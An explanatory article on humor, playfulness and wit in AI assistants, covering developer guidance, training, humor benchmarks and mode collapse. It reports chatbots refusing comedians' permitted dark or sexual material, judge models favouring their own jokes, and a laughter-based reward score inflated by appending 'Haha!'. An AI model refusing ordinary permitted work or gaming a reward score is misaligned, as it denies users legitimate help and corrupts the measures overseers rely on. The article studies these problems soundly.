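# Humor, playfulness and wit in a trustworthy AI assistant

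## What do humor, playfulness and wit mean in an AI assistant, and who asks for them?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Current assistants run on language models, which are neural networks that generate text. The companies that build assistants publish documents describing how they want them to behave. These documents mostly cover safety, honesty and useful work, but some companies also ask for jokes, or at least a light touch. Whether an assistant can be funny and still deserve trust depends a good deal on the kind of humor, and everyday English doesn't distinguish the kinds precisely.

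Suppose a user wants help renaming a file called "final-FINAL-v7". An assistant could answer in any of these ways.

| Term | Meaning | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Humor | Content or behavior meant to amuse, whether or not it succeeds | "Why did the spreadsheet see a therapist? Unresolved references." |
| Playfulness | A readiness to treat a subject or exchange as a game, with or without jokes | "Let's christen it properly. Do you want a sensible name, or one fit for a ship?" |
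| Wit | Humor that depends on quick, apt use of words or ideas and often makes a point | "'Final' is the most hopeful word in your folder." |
| Irony | Saying something one does not mean literally, expecting the listener to see this | "Yes, nobody could ever mix that up with final-FINAL-v6." |
| Sarcasm | Irony aimed at a target, usually as criticism | "How considerate of your colleague to overwrite v6 without telling anyone." |
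| Teasing | A provocation aimed at the listener and softened by signs that it is not fully serious | "I give v7 until Thursday. Kidding, mostly. Shall we use the date instead?" |
| Deadpan | Joking without any outward sign that one is joking | "I have reported this filename to the authorities." |

The terms overlap. Deadpan is a style of delivery, so an ironic or teasing remark can also be deadpan. A reply can be playful without containing a joke. The last reply is not a false report because it is made within a play frame, the shared understanding that the speaker is not making a serious assertion. The opposite is a sincere assertion, which the speaker presents as true and invites the listener to rely on, such as "I have renamed the file." An assistant that can send email should be careful with the line about the authorities, since its user might take it as a sincere assertion.

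Two of the many theories of humor matter here. According to the incongruity theory, which has roots in eighteenth-century philosophy, people laugh when something clashes with what they expected. Many modern versions add that they must also find a second reading that makes the clash fit. For example, "unresolved references" sounds like a patient's trouble until the listener remembers that spreadsheets have references too. The benign violation theory, which the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren put forward in 2010, more specifically holds that something is funny when a person sees it as both harmless and wrong in some way (a breach of manners, morals, logic or even grammar) at the same time. Tickling, for instance, is a mock attack that amuses people only when they trust the attacker. A remark needs both qualities to be funny, since it is merely pleasant if nothing seems wrong and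 an insult or a threat if it doesn't seem harmless. Listeners differ in what they find harmless, which is a difficulty for an assistant because, as OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it rarely knows the user's full situation.

### Where an assistant's manner comes from

The makers of the first popular voice assistants wrote the jokes by hand. After Amazon launched its Echo speaker in 2014, customers chatted with its assistant, Alexa, and told the company they loved its personality. Amazon's *Inside the writers room cranking out Alexa's jokes* describes how the team then wrote more and more material, which was meant to be cheeky, clever and corny but never mean-spirited or profane. Google employed personality designers for its Assistant. In Time's *Google wants to give computer personality*, one of them recalls that the Assistant answered "trick or treat" with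 "smell my feet" one Halloween, and that users voted the line down in large numbers. Because the jokes were scripted, the team knew exactly which one had failed.

Developers influence a language model's humor in stages. At each stage, they can only make some kinds of reply more likely than others, rather than write individual jokes.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The collection includes sitcom scripts, joke books and forum quarrels, and a network that predicts them well has learned a good deal about how different sorts of people talk. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic calls human-like behavior the default result of modern training and says the company would not know how to build an assistant that lacked it. If that is right, the network has some capacity for banter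 before any developer asks for it.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Usually the developer first has the model imitate sample conversations. Next come comparisons: a person, or another model, looks at two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From a large number of these choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives any reply *A* a score *r*(*A*). The standard method assumes that scores and choices have this relation:

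P(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

If two replies have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either; if *A* leads by two points, the rater picks *A* about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring replies, normally with a penalty for straying too far from the model before this step. Because the score is a single number, raters' enjoyment of a joke in one reply and dislike of a blunt correction in another both count on the same scale, with no separate score for "funny".

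Some developers add character training, which is post-training designed to give a model stable traits, values and manner. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) outlines the procedure, which the company first used on Claude 3. Researchers draw up a list of traits. Claude writes messages that people might send relating to a trait, writes several replies to each message with the traits in view, and ranks the replies by how well they fit. The researchers train a preference model (also called a reward model) on those rankings and use it to shift Claude's behavior. No human rates the replies, but researchers closely check how each trait affects the model. Anthropic wants Claude to treat the traits as nudges rather than as rules it never departs from.

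The last stage, the system prompt, needs no training. It is a text that a company places ahead of the conversation, and it can give the model a persona, the character that the model plays in its replies. A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Hal the humorous helper* casts Claude as a knowledgeable and often sarcastic assistant who pokes fun at the situation, the user's questions and itself, without being hurtful. When a user is planning a holiday, Hal teases them with the sarcastic reply "Oh, Europe? How original!" OpenAI also uses a system prompt to adjust its default manner. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the "personality system prompt" in January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and users can change the amount of warmth and emoji in the settings or choose another base style, which have included "Nerdy". A company can withdraw a prompt quickly,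 but a trained trait stays in the model and can show up in conversations that have nothing to do with it.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI (2025) explicitly asks for humor in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the heading "Be warm", the company wants the assistant to show "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" and not take itself too seriously. Under "Be suitably professional", the assistant should by default sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and its replies should be polite enough that a user could show them to a teacher or a doctor.

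These two rules can conflict, and OpenAI handles this by giving each of its rules a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, but a user can override a "guideline" just by the way they write. Warmth and professional tone are both guidelines. If a user opens with "Hello", replying "Yo! What's up?" violates the Model Spec. OpenAI approves the same reply to a user who opens with "yooooooooo", and treats "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as a violation in that case.

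Truthfulness is better protected because it belongs to the next level up, where, OpenAI explains, only an explicit instruction can change the default. In principle, then, the user's tone can affect how freely the assistant jokes but not what it presents as fact.

The worked examples under "Be warm" are much more cautious than the rule. In one, a user is dreading Monday on a Sunday night. The reply that OpenAI approves suggests planning a small pleasure for the next day, perhaps a good coffee, and contains no joke. A livelier reply proposes bribing oneself with a latte and declaring a day of comfortable socks, and OpenAI marks it as a violation because it "is not subtle". In the other example, a user's parents have grounded them for coming home fifteen minutes late. The closest the approved reply comes to humor is a remark that such stories tend to become funny later. Both users are unhappy,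 so the examples may only show when to limit humor. But someone who learned the rule from them would think that OpenAI wants warmth with very little joking.

The assistant may go much further on request. When a user asks for a roast, OpenAI wants the request to generally override the model's default against abusive language. But if a user asks for racist jokes, the assistant should decline and offer sharp jokes that do not punch down. OpenAI also counts lecturing the user about kindness as a violation.

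Both rules are in the Model Spec of October 2025. OpenAI has revised the document since then, but both rules very probably remain. The release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to either one, though both entries mention unspecified small edits. In March 2026 OpenAI still used "Be warm" as an example of a rule that can conflict with another, in this case "Do not lie". When the two conflict, the assistant should be polite but not tell white lies that would work against the user's interest.

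It is harder to say how well the models carry out the request for humor. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. But Guo and Wolfe report results for whole sections of the Model Spec, so there is no separate figure for humor. Such a figure would mean little, because the test averaged fewer than three conversations per clause.

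Anthropic treats wit as part of the assistant's character, while OpenAI treats it as a rule of style. In 2024 Anthropic named "witty conversationalists" among the people whose character one might admire, along with patient listeners and careful thinkers, but none of the sample traits it published for Claude mentions humor. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more direct, and includes "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth" in the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Claude may be more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical discussion, as long as its core identity stays the same. The newsletter Big Technology also lists wit and integrity among the qualities of a good conversationalist that Anthropic wants Claude to show in new situations.

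Microsoft is more cautious. *Define tone and context behavior*, its guidance for people who design assistants, advises them to keep humor rare and low-stakes and never to direct it at the user or the user's situation. It rules out jokes, wit and irony where the stakes are high or something has gone wrong, and it lists "Be engaging" among the instructions to avoid. Hal's joke about Europe would break these rules. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot with a bit of wit and a rebellious streak, and advised people who hate humor not to use it.

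### What "trustworthy" can mean, and where humor gets in the way

Developers also want people to be able to trust their assistants, and "trust" covers three properties. An assistant is honest if it sincerely asserts only what it takes to be true and does not try to mislead people in other ways. It is reliable if it answers correctly, completes its work and signals doubt where it may be wrong. It is safe for third parties if it does not harm people outside the conversation, such as the target of a joke.

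An assistant can have one of these properties without the others. A racist joke that a user requests and enjoys deceives nobody, but it can still injure people who never see the chat. A scrupulously honest assistant can still get half its dates wrong. Anthropic's rules for Claude treat honesty and harm separately. The honesty norms cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Other principles cover harm to others, and they compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect everyone else. Anthropic also counts candor as part of honesty. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", which includes saying what it believes is true and relevant even when that is unwelcome.

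Humor may conflict with each of the three, including safety. If the benign violation theory is right, a joke needs something wrong in it, and developers train their assistants to avoid what is wrong. That training might remove jokes along with insults, and rewarding an assistant for jokes might bring the insults back.

Joking can also conflict with honesty. Ironic and deadpan remarks are often literally false, and only the fact that they are presented as jokes separates them from lies. The listener has to recognize the joke, and in a text chat there is no face or tone of voice to help. It can also matter that the speaker is an AI. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant blames its low spirits on cosmic rays, because the assistant is pretending to have feelings.

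The remaining conflict is between liking an assistant and having warranted trust in it, meaning trust that matches its actual reliability. Amazon gave Alexa more jokes because customers loved them, and found that customers' connection with Alexa grew. People who enjoy an assistant's company may come to rely on it more, though its charm is not evidence that its answers are correct. Anthropic raised a related concern in 2024. It was pleased that users reported finding Claude 3 more interesting to talk to, but added that an excessive desire to be engaging seems an undesirable trait in a model.

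## How funny are current models, and how can anyone tell?

A model can be good at one part of humor and bad at another. Recognizing a joke means telling it apart from ordinary text or, harder, picking the funnier of two jokes. Explaining a joke means saying why it works, and producing one means writing something that amuses people. A playful assistant has to produce humor, but it also has to recognize it to notice when a user is joking and to discard its own weak jokes.

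The best-known early studies gave mixed results. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) had ChatGPT produce 1,008 jokes, and over 90 percent of them repeated the same 25. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical ones. ChatGPT explained real jokes well, but it also made up explanations for jokes that made no sense. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel and colleagues, 2023) tested models on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. The best models were about 30 percentage points less accurate than people at matching captions to cartoons. People preferred human explanations of the winning captions to GPT-4's more than two thirds of the time.

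Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, got a more favorable result. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ordinary people the same humor prompts, and other people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The raters found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as the human ones. They also found its satirical headlines about as funny as professionally written ones from The Onion.

These results are more consistent than they seem. A bare request for a joke lets the model give the likeliest one every time, while a specific prompt forces it to write something new. Someone who rates only a handful of jokes also can't tell that the model gives everybody the same ones.

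Since then, telling humor from non-humor has become fairly easy for models. *SemEval 2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reported that systems were well suited to detecting humor in short texts, though predicting which jokes would divide the raters was harder. In *Memes-as-Replies* (2026), models could pick a clearly funny meme out of a set of unfunny ones. Judging jokes requires choosing among several real attempts at humor, which is more difficult.

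### Jokes that people voted on

The best recent evidence on how well models produce humor comes from MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate), a competition within SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language technology. To get new jokes rather than memorized ones, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) required each joke to contain two words that rarely occur together or relate to a given news headline. Teams could enter in English, Spanish or Chinese, and headlines made up 275 of the 300 test prompts in each language. A separate part of the competition asked for captions to short animated images.

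For each vote, a person compared two jokes on the same prompt and picked the funnier one. According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, the voters were members of the public and paid annotators from Prolific, a service that recruits research participants. The organizers turned the votes into chess-style ratings and gave systems the same rank when the votes showed no clear difference between them.

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 37 teams submitted systems. The paper's baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part. In English, nine of 33 systems shared first place, and the baseline had the highest rating of the nine.

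The systems that failed to beat the baseline were often elaborate. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a joke, writes twelve versions, criticizes them and chooses one. It also looks up examples in a collection of 98 annotated jokes. The final entry ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tied with the baseline in all three languages. In Spanish it was rated 1182 to the baseline's 1140, a lead that means winning about 56 percent of the votes. In English it was rated 1045 to the baseline's 1081. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) had three strong models write 50 candidates per prompt and trained a separate program on human votes to choose among them. Their system also shared first place in English, though its rating was 40 points below the baseline's.

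So a good model with a plain prompt already performs about as well on this task as anyone knows how to make it. The ratings don't show how funny that is, because voters compared the systems only with each other, not with human writers. A system could rank first without being funny, as long as the others were worse.

Comparisons with human writers also have problems. Tikhonov and a co-author found in 2024 that careful prompting could produce jokes comparable in quality to human ones in blind tests. But Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that the human jokes in such comparisons have often already been edited by a comedian or selected by popular vote, while the model's are unfiltered. This puts the model at a disadvantage, whereas a comparison with untrained members of the public, like the one Gorenz and Schwarz made, is more favorable to it.

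All the models named here date from 2025. No human-rated comparisons of models released in autumn 2026 seem to have appeared yet, so today's assistants may be funnier than these results suggest.

### HumorRank, step by step

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often let a model judge instead. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ranked nine models this way in *HumorRank*. Each model wrote a joke for each of the 300 English prompts from MWAHAHA and 400 prompts from Humor Transfer Bench, which adds everyday situations, abstract concepts and other starting points to the headlines. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then judged the jokes two at a time.

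The judge follows the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which the linguists Salvatore Attardo and Victor Raskin published in 1991. The theory describes any joke by six features. Take the one about the spreadsheet that saw a therapist because of "unresolved references":

- The script opposition is the clash between two familiar scenarios, here emotional trouble and a software error.
- The logical mechanism is what makes the clash fit, here the double meaning of "unresolved".
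- The situation is the scene, a visit to a therapist.
- The target is whoever the joke is at the expense of. This one has none, unless the spreadsheet counts.
- The narrative strategy is the form, a riddle.
- The language is the exact wording.

For each pair, the judge names a winner or a tie and gives a short reason. It also labels what worked in the winning joke (such as incongruity, wordplay or conciseness) and what went wrong in the losing one (such as a cliché or an overexplained punchline). Ajayi and Mitra swap the order of the jokes across comparisons because models tend to favor one position. The theory makes the judge's reasons easier to inspect, but it describes how jokes are built and does not rank them, so the result still depends on the judge model's own choice of the funnier joke.

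Comparing all 36 pairs of the nine models on every prompt takes 10,800 judgments for the first set and 14,400 for the second. To reduce that number, Ajayi and Mitra tested a Swiss tournament, a format from chess. It pairs models with similar provisional scores, because comparing closely matched models gives more information, and it avoids rematches. Three rounds need only 12 pairs per prompt and gave nearly the same order as comparing every pair, but the main leaderboards use all 36.

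The last step turns wins and losses into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each competitor has a single strength *R*. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

and the fitting procedure looks for the ratings that make the observed results most likely. This is the same relation that developers use to fit reward models, except that one point of a reward model's score equals about 174 rating points. A gap of 0.5 on the reward model's scale is therefore worth 87 rating points. Since e^(−0.5) is about 0.607 and 1/1.607 is about 0.62, the stronger model then wins about 62 percent of comparisons.

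Ajayi and Mitra looked for cycles in which model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and found none. Such cycles would have made a single strength score per model a poor summary.

To see whether the ranking depended on the judge, they repeated every comparison with a second one, Qwen 2.5 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the ratings on the MWAHAHA prompts:

| Model | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
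|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1308 | 1263 |
| Kimi K2 | 1157 | 1126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115 | 1059 |
| HumorGen-7B | 1093 | 1101 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1038 | 1062 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1015 | 1036 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 977 | 1009 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 761 | 746 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 537 | 598 |

Ajayi and Mitra report a Kendall's tau of 0.889 between the two columns. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that the judges rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs, so with no ties, 0.889 means that the judges agree on 34 pairs and disagree on 2 ((34 − 2)/36 = 0.889). Both disagreements involve Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Llama judge ranks above HumorGen-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the Qwen judge ranks below them.

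Tau can be high even when the judges often disagree about individual jokes, because it compares rankings that each average over thousands of votes. Across both sets of prompts, the two judges gave the same verdict in 83 percent of comparisons.

### A small model trained on jokes

HumorGen-7B is far smaller than the models around it in the table. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts while playing six comic characters, including a cynic, an optimist and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs, and Ajayi and Mitra trained the small model on the top ten for each prompt, 12,000 jokes in all.

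Ajayi and Mitra's model came third of 15 in a tournament on Humor Transfer Bench, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on 42,000 comparisons. Further training on preferences between better and worse jokes brought no clear gain. They also trained versions that reason before they joke, but these usually ranked lower, apparently because they drifted into explaining the joke instead of telling it.

Llama 3.3 70B selected HumorGen's training jokes and also judged the contest, so HumorGen's third place may reflect Llama's preferences rather than people's. The Qwen judge took no part in the selection and rates HumorGen about as highly, which makes the result more credible. But a smaller Qwen model wrote 45 percent of the training jokes, so that judge isn't fully independent either.

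### Do model judges share people's taste?

Ajayi and Mitra published the judging methods that failed. When they asked Llama to grade jokes on four qualities and combined the grades into a score out of 100, 88.5 percent of the scores were exactly 70. A simple scale from 1 to 20 did little better, with most jokes scoring between 13 and 16. Comparing jokes in pairs solved this problem but introduced another, that judges could favor their own jokes. In a trial on five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked their own joke 87.5 percent of the time, and Ajayi and Mitra rejected both as judges. This is weak evidence of favoritism by GPT-5, whose jokes also win 84 percent of their comparisons when Llama judges. It is stronger evidence for Gemini, whose jokes win only 63 percent under Llama.

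The two remaining judges in *HumorGen* agree well, partly because Ajayi and Mitra passed over Gemini and GPT OSS 120B, in part because those models' verdicts were less consistent with those of the two they kept. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong about what people find funny.

The evidence from people is thin. For *HumorRank*, three master's students judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

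α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The three students scored 0.416 among themselves, and 0.432 with the Llama judge included. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That may be true, but both scores could be close to chance, because Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model rather than as "first joke" or "second joke". With nine names in use, the formula sets chance disagreement at about 8/9. But each pair of jokes offers only two names, so two people voting at random would disagree half the time. If wins were spread evenly and nobody declared a tie, they would score 1 − 0.5/0.89, or about 0.44.

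The human check in *HumorGen* is no more reassuring. Three evaluators judged 60 pairs of good jokes and agreed with each other on 31.7 percent. The Llama judge matched their consensus on 58.3 percent, which Ajayi and Mitra call well above chance. But if ties are ignored, coin flips would do at least that well about one time in eight. Both checks deliberately used close contests, so people might well agree with the judge that GPT-5 is funnier than Qwen 2.5 7B. The top and bottom of the ranking are more believable than the middle.

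*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a much larger scale. Cards Against Humanity is a deliberately tasteless party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card they hold. On the game's experimental website, a player sees one sentence and picks one of ten cards. The researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash), showing each model every round twice with the cards in a different order.

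The models picked the player's card 13 to 18 percent of the time, with Claude highest. Picking at random would get 10 percent right. A crude rule that ignores the sentence and picks the card that has won most often in other games gets 19 percent. Two different models chose the same card in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, so they agreed with each other more than with the players. Some of that agreement had little to do with humor. DeepSeek favored the third card in the list and Grok the last. Four of the five models chose jokes about bodies and sex more often than people did, and all five chose fewer about politics and identity.

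This comparison makes the models look worse than they are. The crude rule drew on about 84,000 earlier rounds, while the models got no examples of what players like. Each round also records only one person's choice, so nobody knows how often a second player would have picked the same card. If two players would agree 20 percent of the time, the models are close to the best achievable score. The agreement among models is harder to explain away, because it shows that they share some fairly stable preferences that the players don't.

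Tikhonov and Ivanov show that a program can learn a particular audience's taste in jokes. When they asked a model which of two jokes was better, its answers matched human choices only 32 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They then had a model compare the jokes on 17 features, such as exaggeration, dark humor and a clear punchline, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict human choices from those comparisons. It predicted 64 to 83 percent of choices correctly, depending on the dataset. But the version trained on Reddit votes, which did best on other Reddit votes, fell to 51 and 52 percent on the two other datasets, so a humor score means little without knowing whose taste it predicts.

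### From jokes on request to wit in conversation

All these tests of joke writing tell the model to be funny, and *HumorRank* instructs it to output only the joke. An assistant has to decide whether a joke is welcome and, if it is, make one out of what the user has just said. OpenAI's approved reply to the user who dreads Monday contains no joke, so it would presumably lose every comparison in *HumorRank*. An assistant also normally shows the user its only attempt, while some competition systems choose the best of 50 attempts.

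The benchmarks measure something that wit needs. In *HumorGen*, the judge most often marked losing jokes down for weak punchlines and clichés, and a model that can't avoid those on request is unlikely to avoid them in conversation. But a model that does well on a benchmark won't necessarily be funny in conversation, because humor made for one setting can fail in another. When Ajayi and Mitra trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They suggest that the comedian's material depends on live delivery.

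In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to measure humor inside a conversation. Two models work together on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. One occasionally teases, complains or points out something odd. The other is told to reply naturally, and its instructions don't mention being funny. A third model then continues the conversation as the listener, and the reply scores well if that continuation is likely to begin with laughter.

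This comes closer to what an assistant does, but the score was easy to inflate. When Larson added "Haha!" to the end of a reply, the predicted probability of laughter typically rose more than 500-fold. Laughter from the other speaker earlier in the conversation also raised the score, regardless of the reply. Another measure, meant to reward replies that are surprising but make sense, accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled.

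Larson dropped the second measure and repaired the first by deleting written laughter from the text given to the listener model. The repair worked for "lol" and "hahaha" but not for "xD". Larson then trained a model with the repaired score. The model's overall score, which also rewards staying on topic and not repeating itself, clearly improved, but the part meant to measure amusement rose by only 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. No people rated the replies, so we don't know whether the trained model was any funnier.

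## Does training for safety and user approval make models less funny?

Larson tried to train a model to be funny. People more often suspect that ordinary post-training makes models less funny, and they blame safety. Post-training could do this by teaching a model to refuse risky material, narrowing its output to the most typical jokes, or making its persona more subdued. Refusals come mostly from safety training. Narrowing can come from training on people's approval even where no safety rule applies, and a subdued persona could come from either. The difference matters to developers because relaxing the safety rules would do little for a model that keeps repeating the same harmless joke.

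### Refusing risky material

Comedians complained about refusals early on. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten later online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. The chatbots averaged 54.6 out of 100 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

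The comedians said the chatbots resisted requests for sexual material, dark humor and offensive jokes. One performer with a dark act found that the chatbot stopped providing dark material because it seemed to take the requests as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion, while a third found that the chatbot would write a monologue from the perspective of a white man. Several argued that comedians already discard cruel or unsuitable material themselves, and that the filter did this before they could explore.

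The comedians also found the jokes bland, comparing them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Refusals can't fully explain this complaint, because the bland jokes were the ones the chatbots agreed to write. The comedians also attributed the blandness to the fact that a model has no life experience to draw on, lacks context about its audience, and learns to predict likely words when comedy needs surprising ones. Most thought developers could fix the moderation but considered the lack of experience and context a more fundamental problem.

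The workshops can't show how much the moderation mattered, because nobody tried the same tasks on an unmoderated model. Mirowski and colleagues also expected complaints about censorship and blandness and raised moderation in the discussions, which may have encouraged some of the complaints. The chatbots were also from 2023.

By 2026 refusals look more like an occasional nuisance. In *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 performers from a bilingual Chinese-English stand-up community. Of these, 71.1 percent used models to refine or review their scripts, and 46.7 percent used them to find topics. Among those who used AI, 31.4 percent had encountered safety refusals, 25.7 percent occasionally and 5.7 percent frequently. These percentages fit a group of 35 users, which would mean only two encountered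 refusals frequently. Performers who had encountered refusals were also more inclined to increase their use of models, perhaps because the keenest users use models more and so encounter more refusals.

The survey didn't measure whether refusals made anyone's material less funny, and some comedians may have learned what not to ask. It also covers a single community, so it can't show that refusals have become rarer since 2023. Refusals can also be humorous. *HumorReject* (2025) describes a small Llama model that learned to answer harmful requests with jokes, and its safety rate rose from 97 to 100 percent after the change.

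Refusals make an assistant less useful to a comedian who writes dark material. But most of an assistant's chances to be funny, such as a user's file called "final-FINAL-v7", involve nothing it would refuse.

### Narrowing to the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give an example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about cars. There are many harmless ones, but the model told the same joke every time: the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. The paper traces this kind of repetition, known as mode collapse, partly to the people whose ratings shape the model. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, they will rate familiar text higher than it deserves.

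To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same mark for correctness. They then checked whether raters found the more typical reply more helpful. As a measure of typicality they used the probability that a base model, meaning a model before post-training, gives to the text. Leaving out a noise term, they assume that the score of a reply *A* is

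*r*(*A*) = *q*(*A*) + α log *p*(*A*)

where *q*(*A*) is the reply's true quality, *p*(*A*) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Without any bias, α would be zero. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Reinforcement learning then turns this bias into repetition. If β is the weight of the usual penalty for straying from the base model, the ideal result gives each reply a probability proportional to *p*(*A*) × e^(*r*(*A*)/β). Putting the biased score into this expression gives

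new probability of *A* ∝ *p*(*A*)^γ × e^(*q*(*A*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

So any positive bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1, which makes likely replies even more likely. Suppose the base model knows three equally good jokes and tells them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the power is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by that total gives the trained model's rates, about 78, 17 and 5 percent, even though the raters preferred one joke to another only for its familiarity.

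A rarer joke can still become the most likely one if it is sufficiently better. In this example, the 20 percent joke's true quality must be higher by (α + β) × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.82 points, for it to be as likely as the most common joke. Unbiased raters would prefer a joke with that lead about 70 percent of the time, according to the formula that links scores to raters' choices. Without typicality bias, they would need to prefer it only 57 percent of the time.

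The numbers in the example are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so putting 0.57 into the formula won't predict how repetitive an assistant will be. Two equally correct replies may also differ in quality, since familiar wording is often clearer. The raters were judging helpfulness, and people who rate jokes might well reward surprise, which would weaken or even reverse the bias.

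Typicality bias also can't explain any variety a model loses before it is trained on raters' preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested an open model, Tulu 3, on a poetry task at successive stages of training. Its variety score fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after it was trained to imitate sample replies, and then to 10.8 after it was trained on preferences. About 70 percent of the loss came before the preference stage.

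Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found something similar in Olmo 3, a family of open models, across 15 tasks. One version was first trained to imitate step-by-step answers written by just two other models, and lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in that stage. The preference stage removed only another 4 points. A second version started from the first version's imitation stage, trained on examples from a wider mix of sources, and typically regained about 40 percent of the lost variety. It then lost 23 points in the preference stage. Imitating a narrow set of examples can therefore reduce a model's variety even without preference training, and broader examples can restore some of it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied compared with the text they should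 match, and that more imitation training can correct both too little and too much variety.

### Getting the other jokes back

Zhang and colleagues suspected that a model can still produce the jokes it no longer tells. Asking for one joke gets the most likely one, so their method, verbalized sampling, asks for five jokes and the probability of each. This should produce a likely spread of jokes instead. They had ten models write 30 jokes on each of 100 topics taken from a forum for dad jokes, and compared this prompt with simpler ones. In the table, variety runs from 0 for identical jokes to 100 for unrelated ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality, also out of 100.

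| Model | Variety, one joke per request | Variety, five jokes | Variety, five with probabilities | Quality, one joke per request | Quality, five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 51 | 60 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 58 | 60 | 84 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 53 | 57 | 84 | 76 |
| OpenAI o3 | 49 | 64 | 66 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56 | 63 | 66 | 84 | 81 |

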